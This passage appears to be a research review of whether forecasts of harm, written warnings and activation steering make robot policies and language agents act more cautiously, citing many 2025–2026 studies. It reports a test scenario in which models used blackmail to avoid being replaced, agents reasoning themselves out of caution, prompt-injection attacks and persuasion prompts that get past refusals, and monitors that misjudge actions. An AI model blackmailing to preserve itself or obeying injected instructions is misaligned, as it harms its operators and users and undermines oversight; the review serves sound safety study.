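The tests under familiar conditions used RoboCasa-GR1, in which a simulated humanoid does 24 tabletop tasks. Those under unfamiliar conditions used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and other features of the tasks the policies trained on. The table gives the results at the strongest setting of each intervention.

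| Change to the forecast | Conditions | Change in actions | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise mixed in | Familiar and unfamiliar | Under 1% | No substantial change |
| Order reversed | Familiar | 2.3–2.4% | 6.1–11.1 points |
| Order reversed | Unfamiliar | 12.8–14.4% | 24.2–32.4 points |

Since only the forecast changed, the forecast must influence the action. But heavy corruption of the predicted images did not disturb the policy, which suggests that it doesn't work out what is happening in them and respond to it. The policy may take little more from the forecast than the direction and timing of the movement, and get the details from the current camera image. If so, replacing an intact glass with a broken one in the forecast might hardly affect the action, as long as the images stayed in order.

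The experiment doesn't show how the policy would respond to a realistic false forecast. Noise at a strength of 0.50 can leave much of the original content intact, and a policy trained by denoising has already processed many noisy futures. Reversing the slots creates an input that was probably absent from training, so part of the loss may be a malfunction rather than a response to events in the wrong order. The two benchmarks also use different robots and tasks, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the difference between their results.

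Tang and colleagues also trained matched pairs of policies with and without access to the forecast. Access raised success by 16.1 and 14.9 points on LIBERO-Plus but lowered it by 2.3 and 4.0 points on RoboCasa-GR1. In a separate offline test on recordings from real robots, a policy with access predicted unseen actions slightly better than one without, with a mean squared error of 0.067 compared with 0.073.

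Which part of the forecast matters may also change during a task. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Use Imagination*, studied this on a real robot with five long tasks, such as handing over a plate and packing objects. When they kept the action part from reading the forecast, a larger share of the failures happened while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it. When they disturbed the near, middle and distant parts of the forecast separately, they found that the middle and distant parts mattered more before contact and the near part mattered more during grasping and placing. A false forecast of a distant accident might therefore have little effect on a robot that has already closed its gripper.

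### Forecasts made of noise

A policy can benefit from a forecast before its video network has produced a picture of the future. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) took a policy that normally generates its forecast in ten passes, stopped the video network early, and kept the features it had computed so far. After one pass, the network had processed future slots that contained only random noise. Yet in four tests of generalisation, that single pass improved success by 8.2 to 89.8 points over a policy without future slots. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

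The video network processes the noise together with the current image, and the resulting features help the action part choose a movement. Average success was 94.2% with noise in the future slots, but 54.9% when the researchers trained a version with zeros there and 52.7% when they trained one with learned placeholders. They attribute the drop to the network's earlier training on video, in which it learned to turn noise into images and was never given zeros or placeholders.

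This may help explain why corruption had so little effect in Tang and colleagues' experiments. It also suggests that replacing the finished picture might barely change the robot's action. To change what the robot expects, an engineer might instead have to edit the video network's hidden features, which are much harder to interpret than a picture.

### Policies that skip the forecast

Some policies learn to predict video in training but don't generate a forecast when they act, so an engineer has no forecast to replace. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced this design in *Fast-WAM* and compared it with joint and future-first versions. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, Fast-WAM succeeded 91.8% of the time, the joint version 90.6%, and the future-first version 91.3%. Without video prediction in training, Fast-WAM's success rate fell to 83.8%. Fast-WAM took 190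 milliseconds to produce its actions, while the future-first version took 810. Video prediction in this design resembles a fear signal that acts only in training.

Policies that act without a forecast do worse in unfamiliar situations than those that use one. In a matched comparison, Zhou and colleagues found almost equal success on familiar tasks, 96.9% without a forecast and 97.8% with one. Success was 53.8% without a forecast and 67.7% with one when the scene changed, and 5.9% and 69.9% on new tasks for which the policies had only video without recorded actions. *iWAM* (2026) also reports that Fast-WAM matches a future-first policy in familiar settings but falls well behind on unseen tasks and environments.

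A substituted forecast may therefore have the most influence in unfamiliar situations, where the reversed forecasts also did the most damage. Caution is often most useful in these situations, but so is an accurate forecast, which a false one would replace.

A policy can also save time by predicting something simpler than video. The policy in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) generates compact codes for its planned movements. An engineer could edit these codes, but this would change the robot's plan more directly than its estimate of danger.

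### Accurate forecasts and successful actions

Robots tend to succeed more often when their forecasts are accurate. Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026), in *GreenWAM*, compared the images a policy had predicted with those the camera later recorded. In scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, the policy succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate forecasts and 27% of those with the least accurate. The relation was much weaker in familiar scenes, where success stayed between 86% and 96% except in the 6% of episodes with the largest forecast errors.

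Ruan and colleagues measured the same relation with a score they call action-state consistency:

consistency = exp(−0.1 × d)

where d is the mean squared difference between the predicted latents and those of the image recorded after the robot acted. The score distinguished successes from failures with an accuracy of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA, where chance is 0.5. These figures include only tasks in which successful episodes had the higher average score, so they overstate how well the measure works in general.

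In some of the other tasks, failures scored higher than successes. The robot stalled, the scene stopped changing, and the policy correctly predicted no further change. Ruan and colleagues call this background collapse.

None of this shows that the forecast controls the action. An unfamiliar background could independently worsen the forecast and the action. A robot that has already failed may also create a strange scene that is hard to predict. Sidorov and colleagues partly addressed the second possibility by looking only at the first 100 steps. In the changed scenes, episodes with accurate early forecasts still succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones. But an unfamiliar scene could also cause this pattern, because it is unfamiliar from the start.

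Sidorov and colleagues reviewed 20 failed episodes in familiar scenes and found that the policy had correctly predicted the outcome in 19 of them. It predicted, for example, blocks stacked in the wrong order and an object dropped beside its target, and the robot carried out those actions anyway. This fits Yu's analysis, since a policy that predicts its own usual behavior has no step that compares a bad outcome with a better alternative. The finding also casts doubt on whether inserting a forecast of failure would make such a policy more careful.

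A forecast can control which action a robot takes if a program uses it to select among candidates. Ruan and colleagues generated eight possible futures, each with its actions, and chose the action whose future was closest to the average of the eight. This raised success from 90.2% to 93.0% on RoboTwin and from 66.6% to 67.3% on RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks. Because the rule selects for agreement rather than safety, it would probably reject a single forecast of an accident as unusual, but it would not steer the robot away from an accident that appeared in all eight.

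### The missing test with a dangerous forecast

There seems to be no published experiment that inserted a realistic forecast of an accident into a trained world action model and measured whether the model became more careful. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), one of the studies that come close, adds obstacles and pedestrians to the camera images of driving models, but this changes the present scene, not the forecast. The study also replaced the models' written reasoning with other text. An instruction to stop immediately raised the share of samples without a collision by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, but a model called Alpamayo 1.5 still collided in more than half of its samples. For Alpamayo 2, no change to the reasoning made a difference of more than 2.6 points.

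Other researchers have supplied robots with predicted futures that help them do a task. *LLM-Guided Future Hypotheses for Horizon-Aware Exploration in Multi-Step Robot Manipulation* (2026) gives the controller a generated clip of how an object should move and examines mismatches between the clips used in training and testing. A survey, *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), describes Zero-WAM, which replaces recorded future video with generated video after training. These experiments show that a policy can use a future supplied from outside, but none of the supplied futures warn of danger.

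A test of caution would need several forecasts for the same scene, such as an accident, a careful success and a hurried success. It would also need, as a control, a harmless change that alters the latents as much as the accident forecast does. If the robot slowed down only after the accident forecast, it would be treating the forecast as a warning. If it moved towards the accident, it would be treating the forecast as a goal. If the harmless change had the same effect as the accident forecast, the robot would only be reacting to the change in its latents.

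The accident forecast may be difficult to make, because a realistic video of a particular accident is much harder to produce than a written warning for a language agent. World models that turn collisions into harmless events would not help much. The policy may also not have learned how to respond to such a forecast. Shan and colleagues point out that the recordings used to train world action models rarely contain hazardous outcomes. Designers could add training examples that pair dangerous forecasts with careful actions, but the robot would then have learned from those examples to treat the forecasts as a signal to be careful. A policy trained without them might never do so.

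## Giving language agents warnings and forecasts of harm

A language model can read a warning, so a developer can add one without retraining the model or changing its activations. A robot policy, by contrast, may never have learned what a forecast of an accident means.

A warning such as "this deletion would break the nightly job" is a claim about the world, which the agent can reject if it finds better evidence. Researchers often mix such warnings with instructions to check first, which are not claims about the world.

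### A second model that anticipates pitfalls

In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, which they could query but not retrain. At each step, the agent proposes an action. A separate world model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, predicts where the action will lead, and the program adds this prediction to the agent's context. The agent then keeps its action or chooses another. The program leaves old predictions out of the history, so each one directly affects only one decision.

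The researchers first varied how far ahead the world model predicted. They used ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, and WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites. The table shows the share of tasks completed and how often the agent changed its tentative action.

| Forecast | ScienceWorld: success | ScienceWorld: actions changed | WebArena-Lite: success | WebArena-Lite: actions changed |
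|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | – | 72.7% | – |
| Next observation | 58.5% | 20.1% | 73.1% | 15.9% |
| Up to the next subgoal | 66.7% | 18.2% | 74.1% | 17.7% |
| Whole remaining task | 65.6% | 19.4% | 71.1% | 24.6% |

The forecast up to the next subgoal helped most, although its advantage on WebArena-Lite is small enough to be due to chance. A one-step forecast often reveals too little, and errors can build up in a long one. On the websites, the longest forecast changed the most actions but left the agent slightly worse off than no forecast.

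Negative forecasts were more likely to change the agent's action. Of the forecasts that led to a different action, 76.8% predicted a failure or a lack of progress, compared with 29.0% of those that left the action unchanged. When the researchers passed on only the negative forecasts, success was almost as high, and the number of queries to the agent fell from 36.5 to 26.7 per ScienceWorld task.

They therefore trained a world model, PAWM, to warn the agent only when it predicts a pitfall. Another model compared failed and successful attempts at the same task and marked where the failed ones went wrong. PAWM learned from these examples, and then from whether its warnings helped the agent succeed. They instructed PAWM to predict outcomes instead of giving commands. For example, if a task concerns the metal tin and the agent is about to select a tin cup, PAWM should predict that this will end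 the task with the wrong object, because the cup is only a container made of tin.

With PAWM, success rose to 78.9% on ScienceWorld and 80.4% on WebArena-Lite. PAWM also helped other agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, without further training. Success also depended on how often PAWM gave warnings. In ScienceWorld tests before the final training stage, a version that warned at 3% of steps reached 67.2%, compared with 72.3% for one that warned at 26% and 69.9% for one that warned at 47%.

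Not all of this improvement comes from anticipating danger. Giving the agent the record of a similar solved task raised ScienceWorld success to 70.2%, so other kinds of knowledge about the environment also help. PAWM's training examples also included advice on how to avoid each pitfall. The pitfalls are failures at the agent's own task, which it already has a reason to avoid. An agent might respond less to a warning that an action would complete the task but harm someone else.

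### Advice and blocking in SafePred

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasts to prevent harm by agents that operate a computer. In its main example, an agent changes the system's Python version to get a project running. The project works, but the change breaks the package manager and other services that depended on the old version.

Before each action, SafePred gives its world model, a language model, the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the current plan and a set of safety policies. The model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and lists any policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns this list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, SafePred blocks the action, explains the predicted harm to the agent and offers suggestions for a safer action. The agent then revises its plan and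 tries again.

The threshold is an action constraint. The explanation can change what the agent expects, but the suggestions also tell it what to do.

The SafePred experiments used GPT-4o as the agent. The OS-Harm benchmark covers harmful behaviour on a desktop computer, and the WASP benchmark covers malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Like SafePred, HarmonyGuard gives corrective feedback, but it judges only the current step.

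| Protection | OS-Harm: complied with policy | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: complied with policy | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The general prompt made the agent safer but less useful, whereas SafePred made it both safer and more useful. Better detection explains little of SafePred's advantage, since when the systems labelled recorded WASP actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%.

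A test on 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks helps separate the effect of the advice from that of the blocking. Without the step-by-step advice, the agent still complied with policy in every task but completed only seven. The paper reports a 35.0% completion rate for the full system, which is impossible for 44 tasks and matches the rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. Its other results imply that the full system completed 11, or 25%. Blocking and replanning were therefore enough for compliance, and the advice apparently helped the agent finish tasks another way.

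Removing the long-term forecast lowered compliance from 44 tasks to 41, the same number as with no protection. This suggests that looking ahead helps, but the difference is only three tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test the advice without blocking, so it is unclear how often the agent would follow a warning it was free to ignore. SafePred also nearly doubled the amount of text processed and tripled the running time.

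### Safety rules learned from danger signals

SafePred needs someone to write its safety policies. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had language models write their own rules from very little feedback. The models played small grid games with a visible reward and a hidden score that also counted harm. After a dangerous step, the program flagged it as dangerous but gave no reason. After every three attempts, the model reviewed them and rewrote a short list of rules, which was the only information kept for the next round.

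In one game, a box blocks the direct route to the goal, and pushing the box down traps it permanently in a corner. The direct route earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while a detour earns 43 on both. After one round, a model wrote that "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe". By the final round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually took the detour.

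A person can read, check and correct such a rule, which is much harder with a fear signal that has shaped thousands of network weights. But not all the learned rules are beliefs about danger. Another is an instruction to treat a square with a tempting item as a wall. This resembles the virtual obstacles that make robots keep their distance, except that the model can disobey it.

Reviewing past attempts made some agents less safe when they received no danger signals. In the box game, an agent that knew only its reward adopted a rule never to move away from the goal, which ruled out the safe detour. In a boat race, Claude's usual first plan was safe and had a hidden score of 20, but after Claude reviewed its rewards, the median score was −10. An agent that can revise its own instructions may reason its way out of caution if its only evidence is about reward.

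The rules tolerated some false alarms. When half of all safe steps also triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in a game where the agent has to behave the same way whether or not a supervisor is present. Gallego suspects that missing real dangers would be worse, but did not test this.

### A reminder compared with steering

The most direct comparison between text and activation steering comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. They collected 111 runs in which one of three Qwen models had obeyed such an instruction. They returned each run to the point just before the harmful action, then either added a one-line reminder or steered the model's activations.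 An intervention succeeded if the model dropped the attacker's action and continued with the user's task.

The researchers derived a risk direction from injected and clean text, and steered by adding this vector to the activations:

−α × (current position − normal position) × direction

The position is how far the activations lie along the direction, and the normal position is the average for clean text. A strength α of 1 returns the activations to the normal position, and a strength of 2 moves them the same distance past it. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

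| Intervention | Attack stopped and task continued |
|---|---|
| One-line reminder | 52% |
| Steering at strength 2, halfway through the network | 68% |
| Steering at strength 2, average of three middle layers | 43% |
| Steering at strength 2, average of early and late layers | 5% |
| Steering at strength 1 or less | 16% at most |

Steering worked better than the reminder only in the middle layers and at high strength. Returning the activations to their normal position rarely stopped the attack. The direction distinguished injected text from clean text most clearly in the late layers, but steering there almost always failed. Wang and colleagues think the network's action is already determined by that point. The reminder didn't require choosing a layer or strength, but its success rate also varied, from 47% on Qwen3-32B to 20% on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

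The reminder had little effect on harmless tasks. In 32 contexts without an attack, Qwen3-14B still made a tool call every time and chose the same function in 94% of cases. The researchers reported no equivalent test for steering. They also reported no matched control for steering, so it is unclear how much of the 68% depended on this particular direction.

The direction mainly indicates that someone has inserted an instruction, since a harmless instruction in the same format triggered the detector 98% of the time. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about steering along a direction for harm.

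The researchers built the reminder into a system called DART, which monitors the direction during a conversation and adds a warning when the total shift becomes too large. They tested it on attacks that split a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable. DART detected every attack, and the share that succeeded fell from 84% to 25%. In the attacks that still succeeded, the agents received the reminder but did not refuse. Some harmless conversations also triggered the warning, so the share of harmless conversations without a refusal fell from 93% to 85%.

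A reminder can make an attack more likely to succeed. DART's reminder quotes the suspicious passage, and on one set of data-stealing attacks this raised the success rate against Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%, apparently because the small model took the quotation as a new instruction. Replacing the passage with a note that something had been withheld stopped all of these attacks, and this protection doesn't depend on how the model interprets a warning.

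### Agents that ignore what they have read

An agent can have accurate information in its context and still act on an older belief. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads that there is a knife on the table, then decides that it still needs to find one. The paper studies 100 such cases from trained agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

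To track an agent's beliefs, the researchers added a yes-or-no question, such as whether a key was in a box, to the agent's history. They took the difference between the network's scores for "yes" and "no", then subtracted the difference it gave without any history, to remove the bias of the question itself. Before acting, the agents favoured neither answer strongly. After acting, but before seeing the result, they were confident in the wrong answer. Seeing the result moved the belief slightly towards the truth, but on average it remained wrong. The researchers call this belief inertia.

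The researchers then added a description of the true state to the agents' histories. The agents' measured beliefs became correct, and they completed many more of the tasks. This suggests that the agents could act well once they had the right belief, unlike the grid-world model that walked into a wall it had correctly reported. But the description also repeated the neglected information in a prominent place, so emphasis may explain part of the effect.

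The researchers also developed a self-correction routine in which the agent writes down what it expected its last action to do, compares this with what it observed, and writes an updated belief. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the routine raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate from 47.6% to 49.8%. Asking the model to reflect several times instead gave 46.3% and used more text. The gain was larger for a small Qwen model trained to use the routine, from 70.8% to 79.1%.

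The same routine might help with warnings. An agent that has to state its current estimate of the probability of harm may be less likely to overlook a warning in a long history. Belief inertia could also keep an agent cautious after a check has shown there is no danger. The experiments did not test either possibility.

### Giving the agent another option

Some agents recognise that an action is harmful and take it anyway. In a test from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model working for a fictional company learns that it may be replaced and could use blackmail to prevent this. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's account of the research, reports that models acknowledged ethical violations in their reasoning but justified them by citing the stakes. Instructing models not to blackmail made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

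Wiser Human, an AI safety organisation, tried methods that companies use to discourage employees from abusing their access. It added written compliance notices and channels for the agent to escalate problems. Across ten models, the best version reduced the blackmail rate from 38.7% to 0.85%.

This text may work without changing the agent's estimate of harm. An escalation channel gives the agent a legitimate way to deal with its problem, and a compliance notice might make it expect consequences for misconduct. The agents could still choose blackmail, so the reduction in blackmail came from their choices. However, the result comes from a single artificial scenario, and one of the ten models could have responded much less than the average.

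A cautious tone is also weak evidence that a warning has worked, because a model can write about the harm at length and then cause it, as the blackmail reasoning shows. Nobody seems to have directly measured how often a warning changes only the tone, which would require scoring the agent's words and actions separately. It is also easier to argue an agent out of a written warning than out of a belief implanted by fine-tuning, and the agent may argue itself out of the warning if the harmful action would help it finish its task.

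## Steering a language model's judgement of harm, and whether its actions follow

Steering changes a model's activations, so unlike a written warning, it adds no text to the conversation that the agent could dispute or overlook. It can make the model rate a harmless request as harmful, and in chat the model will often refuse the request too. But when the model has to choose between tools, its judgement of harm can change a lot while its choice barely changes.

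### Computing a harm direction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes an activation for every token. To find a harm direction, researchers record the activation at one layer and one token position for many harmful and harmless requests, and then calculate

direction = (average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests) / length of this difference

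The division gives the direction a length of 1. Steering then adds a multiple of it:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

Here α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers away from harm. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 5) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, −0.8). Steering with α = 5 moves the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. Researchers can build directions for emotions such as fear in much the same way.

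The direction can reflect any difference between the two sets of examples, not just harm. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 harmful requests from one collection and 300 harmless requests from another, so differences in style or length between the collections can affect the result. A bigger problem is that a well-trained chat model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

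### Where a model encodes harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harm from refusal by comparing two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat software adds a marker to show that the user's turn is over. Models have processed the full request at both positions, but they refused harmful requests much less often when the researchers removed the marker.

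The most informative cases were the model's mistakes, where it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests, and the activations for refused harmless requests were close to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by the model's response instead, so accepted harmful requests were close to accepted harmless ones. This suggests that the model encodes harm at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt.

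The directions computed at the two positions also differ. In Llama2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and much less similar in the late layers. Steering towards harm in a middle layer may therefore also push the model directly towards refusing.

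The researchers acknowledge that the activations at these positions could have another explanation. The model may have accepted some harmful requests simply because it misjudged them, in which case the later position could still encode harm. Counting refusals after steering on harmless requests can't show which explanation is right, because adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3 refuse.

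### The reply-inversion test

In ordinary chat, a judgement that a request is harmful and a mere inclination to refuse lead a model to the same answer. Zhao and colleagues designed a test to separate the two. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A judgement of harm then calls for the agreeable answer, "Certainly", while an inclination to refuse favours "No". The table shows the typical answers.

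| Request | No steering | Steering along the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | No | Certainly (steered towards harm) | No |
| How to make a bomb | Certainly | No (steered away from harm) | No |

The harm direction changed the model's stated judgement both ways. In the cake example, it produced the opposite of a typical refusal word, so a general push towards refusing can't explain the result. The refusal direction made the model answer "No" even about the bomb, which in this test means the request is harmless. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mostly triggers the words of a refusal, while the harm direction changes how the model perceives the request.

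The test shows that the harm direction does more than cause refusals, but it can't rule out that the refusal direction has some effect on judgement. If adding the refusal direction had also raised the model's estimate of the cake's danger, the direction's push towards "No" could have hidden the change.

A model's behaviour can also change without much change in its judgement of harm. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests and found that the internal signal of harm stayed largely the same. They used this signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. But the harm direction varies more between categories of harm than the refusal direction does.

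### Steering a preference for risk

A harm direction comes from examples of what the model should recognise. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, instead built a direction from what a model chose. They repeatedly offered Gemma-2-9B two gambles, each with some chance of winning $0, $50 or $100. The gamble that the model chose stayed for the next round, and a new random gamble replaced the other. They assumed that the model chooses gamble A over gamble B with probability

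w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

where w is how strongly the model favours a gamble. If it chooses A three times out of four, then w(A) is three times w(B). Over 3,000 rounds, the gambles it favours remain in play more often, so their frequency gives an estimate of w.

The researchers then asked the model how appealing each gamble was, recorded its activations, and fitted a linear formula that predicts w from the activations. They used the formula's weights as the steering vector. Adding the vector made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The test included choices such as an 80% chance of winning $4,000 or a certain gain of $3,000, and the same choice with losses instead of gains.

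Although the vector was built from preferences, it also changed how risky the model considered 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping or trusting a stranger with personal information. Steering towards risk made the model more likely to describe an activity as "slightly risky" or "a minor offense". The effect on gambles is therefore hard to interpret, because the model might like risk more or might give less weight to the chance of losing.

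The vector changed the model's risk ratings most when applied at layer 8, but changed its choices most at layer 39, close to the output. An engineer who chose a layer by checking the model's ratings could therefore pick one where steering has little effect on its choices.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues built a vector of the same length from words such as "danger" and "hazard", minus words such as "safety" and "protection". It had little effect on the model's gambles. This suggests that the first vector's effect did not come merely from the size of the disturbance, although the comparison vector was not random. It also suggests that a direction for the idea of danger need not control decisions about danger.

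### Judging a tool call and choosing it

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether action follows judgement. The researchers put language models in a simulated workspace with a task, some facts, a policy and several tools. In the main cases, one tool call would work but break the policy. For example, an agent might be able to publish a software package that still needs a review.

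Each case came in two matched forms. In the judgement form, the model said whether to ALLOW or BLOCK the proposed call. In the action form, it chose the next call from several candidates. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. In 16 of 60 test cases, Qwen correctly judged that it should block the call but still preferred that call in the action form. Mistral did this in 35 cases and Gemma in all 60.

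One possible reason is that the information about safety gets lost when the model chooses an action. To check this, the researchers trained a probe on activations from the judgement form and applied it unchanged to the action form. They removed telltale words such as "BLOCK" and tested the probe on types of case it hadn't trained on. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unsafe case above a random safe one, was 0.875 on Qwen, 0.840 on Gemma and 0.756 on Mistral, where guessing gives 0.5. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer for each model, but the information was clearly still present in the action form.

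The probe's ranking carried over better than its threshold. In a separate test with more similar cases, a probe on Qwen ranked every unsafe case above every safe one, but its original threshold gave 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Moving the threshold raised accuracy to 97%. A monitor trained on a model's judgements could therefore fail on the model's actions even when the activations still distinguish safe from unsafe calls.

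### Pushing the judgement and measuring the action

Chen and colleagues then tested whether changing the judgement would change the action. They measured the model's leaning in each form:

judgement score = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)

action score = score of the forbidden call − log(sum of e^score over the other calls)

The score of a call is the average log probability of its tokens. For each measure, the researchers calculated which small change in the activations would lower it fastest. They averaged these changes over 180 training cases, separately for each tool, to get a judgement direction and an action direction. They added each direction at the last token before the model's answer in 60 test cases, which were of types not used in training. At a strength of 1, the added vector was as long as the difference between a case's activations when the policy allowed the call and when it forbade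 it.

The judgement direction reliably pushed the verdict towards BLOCK but hardly changed the action score. At a strength of 1, its effect on the action score was 2.1% of the action direction's effect in Qwen, 3.6% in Gemma and 1.0% in Mistral. In Gemma, this small effect favoured the forbidden call. The ratio stayed below 11% at every strength tested, up to 2 in either direction.

These percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat. The researchers built the action direction to change the action score, so any other direction would seem weak by comparison. A random push of the same size is a fairer comparison, and they used one in their next experiment.

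### Judgement and action in the same text

In real use, an agent might judge an action and then choose what to do within the same text, so Chen and colleagues combined the two steps. The model processed a line with the verdict BLOCK, followed by a request for its final action. Just before the verdict, they pushed the activations along the judgement direction. They kept the written verdict at BLOCK in every condition, so any effect on the action had to come through the hidden activations. As a check, they also applied the action direction at the later step.

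| Model | Push towards BLOCK at the verdict | Later effect on action | Later effect of a random push | Effect of the action direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.17 | 0.0009 | −0.0004 | 0.0435 |
| Gemma | 18.73 | −0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.2118 |
| Mistral | 6.03 | 0.0013 | 0.0015 | 0.0944 |

Positive numbers indicate safer results, and the first column uses a different scale from the others. In all three models, the judgement direction's effect on the later action was statistically indistinguishable from that of the random push.

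An artificial direction might fail because it creates an unusual internal state, so the researchers also swapped activations between pairs of cases that differed only in whether the policy allowed the call. Swapping activations at the verdict step while keeping the written verdict fixed also had almost no effect on the later action.

The result changed when the verdict could vary. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps flipped the written verdict between ALLOW and BLOCK, and the action score then moved by 0.135 in the matching direction. When the verdict stayed the same, the score moved by −0.0007 on average. Only one swap flipped the verdict in Qwen and none did in Gemma, so this evidence comes almost entirely from Mistral.

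A further test supports the same explanation in all three models. When the researchers wrote the verdict into the prompt themselves, BLOCK made the action score 0.10 to 0.15 safer than ALLOW did. The model seems to use a written verdict like any other text in its context, while the activations that produced the verdict have little separate influence. Okcu and colleagues saw something similar in their grid world, where the model's action followed transplanted reasoning text more than edited activations. Making an agent write down its verdict before it acts may therefore influence its actions more than strengthening the judgement internally would.

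### How separate the two kinds of control are

A single average direction could miss other ways the judgement influences the action, so Chen and colleagues found the 16 most important directions for changing each score. In layers where the action direction worked well, the two sets overlapped by between 0.9% and 3.3%, compared with about 0.3% for random sets. When they split the training cases in half and computed the same set from each half, the two versions overlapped by 42–55%, so noise doesn't explain the small overlap between the judgement and action sets.

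They also removed the part of the action direction that lay within the judgement set. In Mistral, the remainder was as effective as the whole direction (0.0240 compared with 0.0238).

Steering the action sometimes changed the judgement too, but not always in the same direction. In Gemma, pushing the model away from the forbidden call made its verdict more favourable to that call in all 60 cases. In Mistral, the same kind of push usually moved the verdict towards BLOCK. An engineer who checked only Gemma's verdict would think the intervention had made the model less safe.

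The study measured changes in the models' preferences between listed calls, and the main results don't show how often the preferred call changed. The study also defined a safe action as one that followed the stated policy, which is narrower than avoiding harm. Even so, it gives strong evidence that a change in a model's stated judgement is not enough to show that its actions will change.

### Refusing in chat and choosing a tool

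Zhao and colleagues found that steering towards harm makes models refuse. They measured a different output from Chen and colleagues, which may explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict. A refusal is a reply that chat models learn from many examples of harmful requests. In the tool experiments, the model compared several specific commands, and the forbidden one was often a reasonable way to finish the task.

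The studies also found their directions differently. Zhao and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while Chen and colleagues looked for the direction that would most quickly change a verdict about a workplace rule. Steering that changes a verdict just before the model writes it may come too late to affect the rest of the model's processing. Neither study added Zhao's harm direction to a model choosing between tools, where it might work better than the judgement direction did.

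Other evidence suggests that behaviour in chat is a poor guide to behaviour with tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the same models with and without executable tools, under the same prompts and policies. Some models that fully followed the policy in text shifted to high-risk behaviour when they had tools. The study covers only one simulated domain, but it shows that the gap can appear without any steering.

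### Training harm and refusal to occur together

If a model recognises harm without acting on it, developers can try to train the missing link. HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, does this for refusals in chat. They measure how far the model's activations point along the harm direction and the refusal direction, as cosines p_harm and p_ref. For a harmful request, training minimises

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

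where m is the lowest acceptable value. Suppose m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training increases the refusal signal. For a harmless request, training penalises both signals whenever they are above zero.

The researchers apply the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. They found that a model sometimes fails to recognise a harmful request but recognises the harm in its own answer as it writes. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

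The table compares HARC with ordinary training on the same harmful and harmless examples, and with RepBend, an earlier method that also changes a model's internal representations. The first column is the average success rate of four kinds of attempt to get harmful answers. The second is the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests. The last column is the average score on five tests of general ability.

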